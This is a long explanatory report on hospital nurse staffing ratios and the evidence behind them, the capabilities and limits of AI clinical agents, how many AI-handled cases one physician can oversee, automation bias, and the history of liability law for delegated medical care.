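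This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one point in time, but Queensland did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, and fewer than a third of nurses answered the surveys that measured staffing. The effect also seems a little large for the change in staffing. The odds of death fell by about 17% relative to the comparison hospitals. McHugh and colleagues put the effect of one fewer patient per nurse at 7%, so a 17% drop would take between two and three fewer patients per nurse. The limits probably did not change staffing that much, since most of the hospitals with reliable data still had more than 4.5 patients per nurse afterwards. Some of the improvement may have come from chance or from other changes in those hospitals.

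California passed the first American law setting minimum nurse staffing ratios in 1999. From 2004 it required one licensed nurse for every six patients on medical and surgical wards, and soon afterwards one for every five. Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2012 that staffing improved in hospitals that had been below the minimum, but measured patient safety did not. Barbara Mark and colleagues reported in *Health Services Research* in 2013 that in some California hospitals, deaths after complications fell more than in other states, but infections rose more.

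Several things could explain why California's results were weaker than Queensland's. California lets licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, fill part of the quota. Hospitals may have paid for the additional nurses by cutting aides or other staff. Researchers count complications using billing records, which are not very accurate. But the Pennsylvania study may also have overstated what additional nurses would achieve.

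### Confounding, cost and shortages

Aiken and colleagues acknowledged in 2002 that their data could not rule out that poor outcomes lead to low staffing, rather than the reverse, since a hospital with a bad reputation might struggle to hire nurses. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single profession may overstate that profession's effect, since a hospital short of nurses may be short of doctors too.

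*The Association between the Mental Health Nurse-to-Registered Nurse Ratio and Patient Outcomes*, a review of psychiatric nursing, found that 15 of 20 studies of nurses' education and patient outcomes came from an overlapping group of researchers. They used essentially the same survey method, so if it has a flaw, repeating it in another country will not reveal it.

The best reply to these criticisms is that Needleman's team and the English and Japanese researchers used different methods and still found more deaths when nurses were short. A hospital's reputation and the quality of its surgeons do not change from week to week. Understaffing therefore very probably causes some deaths. The figure of 7% per patient is much less certain and should not be used as a precise forecast for any one hospital.

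Opponents of fixed ratios also argue that there are too few nurses for hospitals to hire. A hospital that cannot meet a ratio may have to close beds, and patients may wait longer or travel farther. In England, about one in ten registered nurse posts was vacant, according to *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*. Supporters reply that heavy workloads are one reason nurses leave. In the Pennsylvania survey, 43% of nurses who were burned out and dissatisfied intended to leave their jobs within a year, compared with 11% of those who were neither.

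Wells and Park go further and call the American nurse shortage a myth. Federal projections suggest that the shortage depends on location, with a shortfall of registered nurses in 2037 of 13% outside metropolitan areas but only 5% within them. A rural hospital might be unable to meet a staffing ratio that a city hospital can meet by raising pay.

### The repeal of the federal nursing-home rule

This argument about rural staffing helped end the only national attempt at a numerical minimum. In May 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programs, issued a rule requiring nursing homes to have a registered nurse on site at all times. The rule also required at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides.

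The rule never took effect in practice. Two federal district courts struck down its main requirements in 2025, and that July Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. The Justice Department withdrew its appeals in September, according to VHCA's *CMS issues rule repealing minimum staffing mandate*, a statement from a nursing-home trade group. CMS then repealed the requirements in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards* (2025), which took effect on February 2, 2026.

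The older standard, which requires a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day, is back in force. For a home with 100 residents, the 2024 rule would have required 55 hours of registered nurses' time each day, about seven times the current minimum. Homes must still assess what staff their residents need, according to AONL's *CMS repeals minimum staffing requirements for nursing homes*.

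CMS gave Congress's ban on enforcement as its first reason for the repeal, and also cited the risk that nursing homes in rural and tribal areas would close. That risk was real, although the 2024 rule had included exemptions. CMS was careless with some of its evidence, writing that only 63,720 people would be working as full-time registered nurses in 2030. The country has around three million registered nurses, so someone had almost certainly mistaken a projected shortfall for the total.

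### Surveillance

Researchers have proposed three main ways that more nurses could prevent deaths. The first is surveillance, which means watching patients closely enough to notice when they get worse. Aiken and colleagues called registered nurses "an around-the-clock surveillance system". Before Queensland set its limits, nearly one in three nurses there said their ward had too few staff to detect early signs of deterioration.

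Software can supply part of this, because it can read every pulse and blood test as it arrives, without fatigue or breaks. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues described a system at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California that predicted which patients were likely to deteriorate. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, deaths within 30 days were about 16% lower where the system was running. But specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and contacted a team at the hospital. The result is therefore good evidence for combining software with additional nursing work, but it provides no evidence that a hospital could use the software and cut nurses.

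Prediction tools can also fail badly. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that a widely used sepsis alert missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Newer models are likely to do better, but they can still use only recorded information. A nurse helping a patient to the bathroom may notice that he is confused or unsteady before anything shows on a monitor. If a hospital uses an agent to justify fewer bedside visits, the hospital loses some of the observations that the agent needs.

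### Missed care

The second explanation is missed care, necessary work that nurses skip or delay for lack of time. A nurse with eight patients might give an antibiotic late or leave a patient in bed after surgery, which makes blood clots more likely. Sermeus (2016), in *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, reported that one in four nurses in the RN4CAST surveys lacked the time to watch patients properly, so missed care and poor surveillance overlap.

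An agent could do some of the missed work itself, such as explaining discharge instructions or asking about pain. Most of the rest is physical, and the software can help with it only by freeing nurses' time. For example, Oracle's clinical agent now lets American nurses search patient charts by voice and drafts nursing summaries, according to *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool* (Hughes, 2026).

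Whether patients benefit depends on what the hospital does with the time that software saves. Suppose a nurse has five patients on a 12-hour shift and spends three hours charting. That leaves 108 minutes for each patient. If software cuts the charting to two hours, each patient gets 120 minutes. But if the hospital then gives her a sixth patient, the charting grows to 2.4 hours and each patient gets 96 minutes, less than before the software.

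### Failure to rescue

In 1992, Jeffrey Silber, who led the study of anesthesia and surgical deaths in Pennsylvania, introduced a measure called failure to rescue. It counts deaths among patients who develop a complication, such as pneumonia or shock. A patient's risk of a complication depends largely on how sick she already was, but her chance of surviving it depends more on the hospital. In the 2002 Pennsylvania study, 23% of surgical patients had a major complication, and 8.4% of those patients died. Aiken and colleagues estimated that eight patients per nurse instead of four would mean 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients with complications.

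If a patient starts bleeding internally after an operation, someone has to notice the rising pulse, recognize what it means, reach a doctor, and start fluids or blood. An agent could do the first two steps and place the call, but it cannot put in the intravenous line needed for fluids or blood. A ward with excellent alarms but too few nurses might detect every emergency and still respond late, especially if two patients deteriorate at once.

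The renewal case involved all of these failures outside a hospital. The overdue potassium test was missed care, nobody monitored the woman between renewals, and the rescue began only when she reached the emergency room. In many clinics, a nurse checks a renewal request against the patient's chart before a doctor signs it. If an agent without access to the chart replaces that nurse, the clinic loses the person most likely to have noticed the fourteen-month gap. But if the woman had no regular clinic, an agent that phoned her every two weeks to ask about weakness or new painkillers would give her monitoring she didn't have before.

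### What AI nurse agents do now

Hippocratic AI, a California company, sells voice agents that make calls of this kind, phoning patients before procedures, after they leave the hospital and between appointments for chronic illness. In August, Hippocratic AI (2026) announced a new generation of "orchestrators" that would pursue a health outcome rather than complete a single task. In November, Pennic (2026) reported in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* that the company's latest model replies within 278 milliseconds, about as long as a pause in human conversation. That speed makes calls feel natural but isn't evidence of better patient outcomes.

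The published evidence for these agents comes largely from Hippocratic AI and its partners. In a 2024 paper on the first version of its model, the company had more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians pose as patients and rate the calls. They rated the system about as highly as human nurses overall, including on safety. This is a useful test of conversation and medical knowledge, but a clinician posing as a patient knows which symptoms matter and describes them clearly. Real patients may be deaf, frightened or confused, or may leave out the most important detail.

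Nvidia, the chip company that works with Hippocratic AI, has claimed that the agent can outperform nurses at detecting toxic doses of over-the-counter drugs (Wells, 2026, *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*). The claim is plausible because the task is mostly recalling dose limits and comparing them with what the patient reports taking, but this task is a small part of nursing. Wells criticizes Hippocratic AI for building its business on the premise that AI can effectively replace nurses.

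A stronger study would randomly assign discharged patients to a call from the agent, a call from a nurse or no call, and then compare readmissions and deaths. The comparison matters because many hospitals call few of their discharged patients, so an agent could be worse than a nurse and still help. It could also do harm if it replaced nurses who were already making the calls.

### The unions' objections

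National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, published a survey of nurses in May 2024 under a headline stating that AI "degrades and undermines patient safety". Its members have an interest in keeping their jobs, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. This makes the survey less reliable as a measure of how common the problems are, but doesn't make the individual complaints wrong. Wells and Park, who cite the survey, add that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without any guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. A nurse may then have to answer to her nursing board for following the software or to her manager for ignoring it.

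Some unions have turned these concerns into contract terms. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). Contract terms can address a new product sooner than legislation can, but they protect only that hospital's patients, and only while the union can enforce them.

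A dispute in New York is now testing such terms. Montefiore, a Bronx hospital, told a dozen nurses that a contract with Datavant, a company that uses AI heavily, would replace their jobs, according to Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026). The New York State Nurses Association argues that this violates protections its members won in a strike. The nurses analyzed insurance claims, according to Truthdig's *Bronx Nurses Replaced by AI* (2026), so research on bedside staffing has little bearing on whether replacing them will harm patients. The change may still matter to the nurses and to patients whose insurers refuse to pay.

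### Whether an agent can count toward a ratio

If an AI agent could legally count as a nurse, a hospital could meet a staffing minimum by buying software. The main rules don't allow this because they require a minimum number of people.

| Rule | Minimum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, medical and surgical wards | One licensed nurse per five patients | In force |
| Queensland, general adult wards in 27 public hospitals | One nurse per four patients by day and seven at night, on average | In force since July 2016 |
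| Federal nursing-home rule of 2024 | A registered nurse at all times; 3.48 nursing hours per resident per day | Repealed from February 2026 |
| Current federal nursing-home rule | A registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day | In force |

California's staffing ratios count licensed nurses, and software cannot get a nursing license there. Oregon bars AI agents from using a nurse's title. No known staffing law counts software toward a ratio.

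Most American states set no fixed ratio for ordinary hospital wards. Hospitals in those states set their own staffing targets, often with software that estimates how much care patients need. A manager could lower the target because an agent has taken over some of the work, and no regulator would have to approve the change. The agent would then count toward staffing in practice, without any law allowing it.

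This would also make the effects harder to study. Needleman and colleagues could identify dangerous shifts because the hospital had a credible target and recorded when staffing fell below it. Suppose a ward needs 100 nursing hours per shift and the hospital lowers its target to 92 because an agent now handles discharge instructions. A shift with 92 hours would no longer count as short, even though the ward would have one nurse fewer than before.

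## Supervision: how much one clinician can oversee

A supervision ratio is the number of practitioners, or of cases handled by an AI agent, that one clinician oversees. How many cases the clinician can oversee depends on what she has to do for each one and how many need her at the same time.

### Before, after, by sample or on call

A physician who reviews a prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy can correct any error she notices. But the patient has to wait for her, which matters if the tablets run out on a Friday evening.

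A physician who reviews a renewal afterward can't stop the prescription, but she may still prevent harm if the drug acts slowly. In the renewal case, the woman reached the emergency room three weeks after the agent renewed her drugs. A physician who read her file the next day and ordered a blood test would probably have caught the problem in time. If an agent had started a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, a physician reviewing the case the next day could only have discovered what went wrong.

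With sampling, the physician reviews only a fraction of the cases. This gives a rough idea of how often the agent is wrong and can uncover a fault that affects many patients, but it does little to protect patients whose cases aren't reviewed.

A physician on call waits for the agent, the patient or the pharmacist to ask for help. She can prevent harm in the cases they bring to her, but she won't hear about an error that nobody has noticed. The agent in the renewal case never looked for a blood test, so it had no reason to call anyone. Utah's agreement with Doctronic starts with review before each renewal and ends with monthly sampling. Physicians are available for escalated cases throughout.

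### Anesthesia and the limit of four

Anesthesiologists often direct several nurse anesthetists at once, each of whom stays with one patient. Medicare pays for this "medical direction" of up to four cases at a time. Federal regulations require the anesthesiologist to examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anesthesia plan, take part in its most demanding steps, such as putting the patient under and waking her, and make sure that qualified people do the rest. The anesthesiologist must also check on each patient frequently, stay close enough to treat emergencies immediately, and provide any care needed afterward.

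The limit is a condition of payment, so an anesthesiologist may legally take a fifth case. Medicare then calls the work "medical supervision", according to *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a page from the Medicare claims processor Noridian. An older Medicare Carriers Manual allowed only three base units for each such procedure. Base units are the part of an anesthesia fee that normally reflects the procedure's complexity. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services also uses a four-patient limit in its Medicaid payment rules.

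Meeting all those duties for even two patients can be difficult. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, used a year of records from 24 operating rooms to count, minute by minute, how many patients were at a critical point, such as going under, waking up or having prolonged low oxygen. There would have been too few anesthesiologists for at least five minutes on 35% of days with one for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three.

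Most of the shortages came before 8 a.m., when many operations start together. If the hospital had staggered those starts or brought in more anesthesiologists early, one anesthesiologist for every three rooms would have been too few on only 14% of days, or on 62% if the same staff also had to cover breaks. Abouleish and Stead objected in a letter that in practice a case may wait until an anesthesiologist is free. That is a fair point about planned steps, but a patient who has stopped getting enough oxygen needs help immediately. The study did not measure harm to patients.

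*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) measured harm among 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The study matched patients who had similar health, operations and hospitals.

| Overlapping operations per anesthesiologist | Patients who died within 30 days or had a major complication |
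|---|---|
| More than one, up to two | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% |

The highest of these groups had about one more death or major complication per 145 patients than the lowest. Because the researchers combined deaths with complications, the figures don't show how much deaths alone increased. The researchers also didn't assign workloads at random, and when an anesthesiologist has four rooms, the surgeons and recovery nurses may be stretched that day too. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, said that anesthesiologists should cover four rooms only when they think it is safe, and that others still need to replicate the findings.

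The limit of four doesn't carry over directly to AI agents. A nurse anesthetist stays with the patient and can begin treatment while the anesthesiologist is on the way, whereas a patient using a renewal agent may have no clinician present. Most renewals can wait a few hours, though, so one physician could oversee many more renewals than operations.

States also limit how many practitioners one physician may supervise. Texas generally lets a physician delegate prescribing to at most seven nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and Missouri allows six in its collaboration agreements. Florida raised its limit for physician assistants from four to ten in 2021. These caps also limit the number of patients, because one person can see only so many in a day. Seven nurse practitioners who each see 20 patients a day would treat 140. An AI agent could renew thousands of prescriptions in a day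 and count as a single practitioner.

### Automation bias

A ratio also works only if the supervisor notices a mistake when she looks at it. People often accept wrong output from software even when they have the information to reject it, a tendency called automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

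Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians would do better without the software.

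Explanations from the software may not help supervisors much. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that clinicians also defer more when an answer is hard to check. This is a problem for supervision because the cases that most need a second opinion are often the hardest to verify.

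Clinicians may also doubt the software and still follow it. In a small 2026 experiment, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The researchers contrast this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall and more on its correct advice than on its errors. More training also appeared to protect clinicians strongly in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, though only about 20 residents took part. A specialist checking work in her own field may therefore be a much better supervisor than the cheapest physician the company can hire.

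Software can also help reviewers decide where to look. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). In the renewal case, a second model might have flagged that the file contained no potassium result, which would have been reason enough to stop. The method would fail where all the models miss the same error.

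Errors were much more common in these experiments than they would be in a service good enough to use, and rare errors are easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people doing a task like baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A physician who has just approved several hundred correct renewals may be even less likely to catch a wrong one than the physicians in the earlier experiments, who had just seen several errors.

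### Losing the skill to check

Supervisors may also get worse at the work they supervise. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, all of which had begun using AI in other colonoscopies to help find precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these patients before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward.

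The most likely explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the software to direct their attention. But the researchers compared two periods without randomizing anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Judging a prescription is also a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, and it could decline more or less.

If something similar happens with renewals, a physician who only approves an agent's decisions would become a weaker check the longer she did it. New doctors might never learn to make those decisions on their own. A company could guard against this by having its physicians decide some renewals without seeing the agent's recommendation, which would also give it a better measure of how often physicians and the agent agree.

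### Google's test of delayed review

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a system designed around a supervising physician. A version of Google's diagnostic agent, AMIE, interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or individual advice. A second program checked each reply and rewrote any that broke this rule. The agent then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. Later, a physician read the note and the full transcript, edited what she wanted, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The paper calls this asynchronous oversight, because the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview. It is still review before action, since no diagnosis or individual advice reaches the patient without her approval.

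Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with the agent, with early-career physicians, and with nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians worked under the same restrictions as the agent, and the supervising physicians didn't know who had done each interview. The agent's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. The researchers caution that the study probably understates the clinicians' abilities, because they had no training in this unusual way of working.

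Independent physicians judged that supervisors' edits improved the agent's list of possible diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made it worse in about 22%. When a nurse practitioner or physician assistant had done the interview, edits improved the list in about 17% of scenarios. These results may partly reflect different ideas of what a note is for, since supervisors often shortened the notes. Supervisors were better at correcting false details. One of the agent's notes left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Supervisors could catch such mistakes by comparing the note with the transcript. A reviewer may add more by checking facts against an independent record than by second-guessing a diagnosis.

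Supervising the agent took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician who could hold 12 consultations a day could supervise about 20. That would be a large gain for a busy clinic, but far short of one physician overseeing hundreds of patients. In interviews afterward, supervisors said that reviewing and editing took considerable effort, so they might not be able to keep up that pace all day.

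One clinician can oversee more work when the tasks are simpler. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) described software that helps program brain stimulators and cuts the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to 5, including her review. Closer supervision takes more time. Vedadi and colleagues report that at Alan, a telehealth company, a general practitioner has to rate every reply from its chatbot within 15 minutes. This lets the doctor correct a bad reply during the conversation, but requires a doctor to be available whenever patients are chatting.

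### What a sample can find

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 prescription renewals and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. A clinician who reviews a random 10% sample, or 1,000 renewals, will see about 10 of the errors. If she catches 80% of those, she will find about 8. About 92 patients will keep taking a drug that someone should have questioned, and the 8 whose errors she finds will already have their prescriptions.

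The sample is more useful for finding faults that the agent repeats. If a single fault causes 10 of the 100 errors, the reviewer has about a 57% chance of finding at least one of them. The developer could then search for the other affected patients and correct the agent.

Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 patients have no recent blood test, and this group accounts for 60 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer picks her 1,000 cases from that group, she will see about 30 errors and catch 24, three times as many as before. She would still need some random cases, because a sample of only the risky patients can't show how the agent does with everyone else.

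A run of error-free reviews is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it may seem. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/*n*. Statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for *p*, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Reviews with no errors | Error rate could still be as high as | Errors that would mean in 100,000 renewals |
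|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 20 |

Utah requires 250 reviews before a group of drugs can leave the first phase of Doctronic's pilot. Even if all 250 were clean, the agent could still be wrong in one renewal in 83. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 5,000, a company would need about 15,000 clean reviews.

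The table also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80%, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 250 clean reviews. If they can't detect a certain kind of error, such as missed kidney failure in a file without blood tests, clean reviews provide no evidence about it.

### Whether a human must always review

Many clinicians think a person should approve every prescription. A physician may know the patient, can call them, and can refuse when something seems wrong for reasons the developer didn't anticipate. The physician can also lose their license. There is very little evidence yet on agents that prescribe without this check. LaRocco and colleagues knew of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. It involved a drug for transplant patients, and physicians could veto the software's decisions.

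Critics reply that a required review can easily become a formality. If a company handles 10,000 renewals a month and employs one full-time physician to approve them, she has about 58 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a list of drugs, but not to look for a missing laboratory result. The patient waits longer, and the company can tell regulators that a doctor approved every case. If something goes wrong, the doctor is the obvious person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

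The people who build and use these systems know about the problem. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025, before Utah's pilot began. Nearly all said that clinical AI still needed human oversight, and one suggested that "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation". In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, one clinician described AI as "just another source of liability with limited improvement in patient care". The interview sample was small and partly recruited through referrals, but both groups' worries fit experiments showing that people check software poorly.

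One alternative is for the agent to act when it is confident and stop when it isn't, which would let physicians spend their time on doubtful cases. In the same survey, 67.4% of clinicians said they would not permit AI to prescribe without such a mechanism, provided that its confidence matched its accuracy. Only 5.3% thought the AI company should be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold. However, this approach depends on the agent recognizing that a case is doubtful. An agent can be very confident about a renewal because it has never seen the laboratory result that would change its decision.

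The critics are right that a hurried look at the agent's own file adds little, and in the renewal case it would probably have changed nothing. A fixed rule that blocked spironolactone renewals without a recent potassium test would have protected the woman better, provided that the agent had to see the result rather than rely on her word. A physician could then have spent ten minutes arranging her test instead of one minute approving her renewal. But under such a rule, some patients without a recent test would run out of a drug they need.

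New agents still need review, because physicians have to examine the early cases to find out which rules the agent needs, and nobody can yet write them all in advance. But *From model failure to system harm* cites research arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough unless she also has the knowledge, attention, authority and opportunity to intervene. A state that requires review should therefore require that the reviewer have the records and the time to do it. A state unwilling to do this should admit that the agent is working without supervision.

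### What a ratio for AI agents would have to measure

A limit on the number of agents per physician would be useless, because one agent can handle any number of patients. A limit on cases per physician would be better, but the work per case varies too much for a single number. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests a day and escalates 28% of them, the rate for Doctronic's agent in its first five months. If each of the 280 escalations takes a physician five minutes, they would take about 23 hours, or full shifts for three physicians, before anyone has reviewed the other 720 requests.

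If the company adjusts the agent to escalate only 10% of cases, one physician can almost handle the work in an eight-hour day. The company could then report that each physician oversees three times as many patients, even though the patients are no healthier. A regulator would have to check how many of the cases the agent stopped escalating should have gone to a physician.

Epstein and Dexter found that the morning peak determined how many anesthesiologists the hospital needed, which the average workload would not have shown. Renewal requests probably peak too, such as after a holiday weekend. A renewal can usually wait longer than a patient in an operating room, so the rule could set a maximum wait based on how many days of tablets the patient has left.

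The most useful measure would be the share of errors the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they check. A state could similarly require a company to add invented prescription renewals to its physicians' queue, some with an overdue blood test or a dangerous dose, and to remove them before they reach a pharmacy. If physicians caught 90% of the planted errors at 20 cases an hour but only 50% at 60, the state would have a reason to set the limit nearer 20. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which might keep them more alert.

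The physician also needs the power to act on what she finds. An anesthesiologist who sees a problem usually has one patient to treat. But if a physician reviewing an agent's work one morning finds three spironolactone renewals without a potassium test, the agent has probably made the same mistake with many other patients. She should be able to stop the agent from renewing the drug for anyone until the developer has found the cause.

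## Liability for delegated care when the delegate is a person

For more than a century, courts have had to decide who pays when a doctor delegates work to a nurse, an intern or another doctor and that person injures a patient. Suppose a nurse practitioner replaces the agent in the renewal case. She works for the deployer and, like the agent, renews both drugs without seeing or asking for any laboratory results. The reviewing physician again never sees the case.

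### What the patient has to prove

The patient's malpractice claim against the nurse would have four parts:

1. Duty of care. A clinician who agrees to treat someone almost always owes one.
2. Standard of care. Another nurse practitioner would probably testify that a careful colleague would have asked for a recent potassium test.
3. Causation. A potassium test that day would probably have kept the patient out of the hospital.
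4. Harm that a court can compensate, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain.

Courts judge the nurse by what clinicians knew at the time. In 1947, two men were paralyzed from the waist down after minor operations at an English hospital. Disinfectant had seeped into their spinal anesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found no negligence, because competent anesthetists did not know of this danger until a textbook described it in 1951. The nurse in the renewal case couldn't use this defense, since the risk of high potassium with these two drugs is well known.

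Causation is often harder to prove. Martin Wilsher, born prematurely in an English hospital, received too much oxygen and lost most of his sight. Levy notes in *Wilsher revisited* that his case against the hospital failed in the House of Lords on causation. Excess oxygen was one of several conditions that could have damaged his eyes.

If the patient proves all four points, the nurse is liable. But a nurse may not have enough money or insurance to pay for a serious injury, so the patient's lawyer will also look for a doctor or an organization to sue.

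### Hospital immunity and its end

Employers are ordinarily vicariously liable for their employees. American courts, which often call this rule *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), exempted hospitals from it for decades.

Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. By her account, she agreed to be examined under ether but refused an operation. A surgeon removed a tumor while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost several fingers. In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the New York Court of Appeals that a surgeon who operates without consent is liable, but that the hospital was not.

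Courts had given two reasons for this immunity. The first was that a patient who accepts charity gives up the right to sue the charity. Cardozo did not rely on it, because Schloendorff had never agreed to the operation. He relied on the second, that a hospital only finds doctors for its patients and does not treat patients through them. He reasoned that nurses were also carrying out the doctors' orders when they treated patients, so they were not the hospital's servants in that work. He also worried that liability might lead charities to limit their activities.

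New York's courts later narrowed the immunity by holding hospitals liable for their employees' "administrative" mistakes but not their "medical" ones. This led to odd results, such as a ruling that giving blood to the wrong patient was administrative but giving the wrong blood to the right patient was medical.

The same court abandoned the distinction in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957). Before an operation on Isabel Bing, an anesthetist and a nurse employed by the hospital had painted her skin with a flammable antiseptic. The nurses had been told to remove any stained sheets but did not check for them. When the surgeon applied a hot instrument, the vapor caught fire and burned her severely. Judge Stanley Fuld held that a hospital should be liable on the same terms as any other employer. The patient has to show that an employee negligently injured her while acting within the scope of employment. A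 nurse who renews a prescription as part of her job is acting within that scope, whereas one who secretly sells pills to a neighbor probably is not.

Fuld pointed out that hospitals now had large salaried staffs, charged for treatment and could buy insurance. Chief Judge Conway agreed that Bing should win but wanted to keep the immunity. He wrote that very few voluntary (charity-run) hospitals finished a year without a deficit, and that the immunity had helped them survive.

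### Borrowed servants and the captain of the ship

When hospitals were immune from liability, the surgeon was often the only person worth suing over a mistake by a hospital's nurse or intern. Courts could hold the surgeon liable under the borrowed servant rule. Under that rule, someone who borrows another employer's worker is liable for the worker's negligence in a task if the borrower has the right to control how the worker does it.

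In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an obstetrician asked for a particular hospital intern to look after the baby during a caesarean. The mother bled heavily and needed the obstetrician's full attention. Meanwhile, the intern squirted too much silver nitrate, a caustic drug used to prevent infection, into the baby's eyes and did not rinse them. The child lost one eye, and the other was permanently scarred.

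Nobody accused the obstetrician of a mistake of his own. But he testified that everyone in the operating room had to follow his orders. Justice Horace Stern of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania compared him to the captain of a ship and quoted an earlier judgment that "Responsibility is commensurate with authority". A jury could therefore find that the intern was the obstetrician's servant during the operation, even if the intern was also serving the hospital. The dissent objected that the obstetrician had not hired or paid the intern and could not fire him.

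Stern limited the surgeon's liability to the operation itself. The court kept to that limit in a 1950 Pennsylvania case, finding that a surgeon was not negligent when an intern left two stitches in a patient. But in *Yorston v. Pennell* (1959) it upheld damages against a surgeon for the errors of an intern and a resident whom he did not employ and was not watching. The patient had shown a nurse and a junior intern a note from his doctor saying he must never receive penicillin, but the hospital gave it to him anyway. As in the renewal case, the information that would have prevented the harm existed but did not affect the decision.

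The court applied the same reasoning to an anesthetist in *Rockwell v. Kaplan* (1961). The surgeon admitted that he could have told the anesthetist to stop, and the court held that a right of control counts even if the surgeon never uses it.

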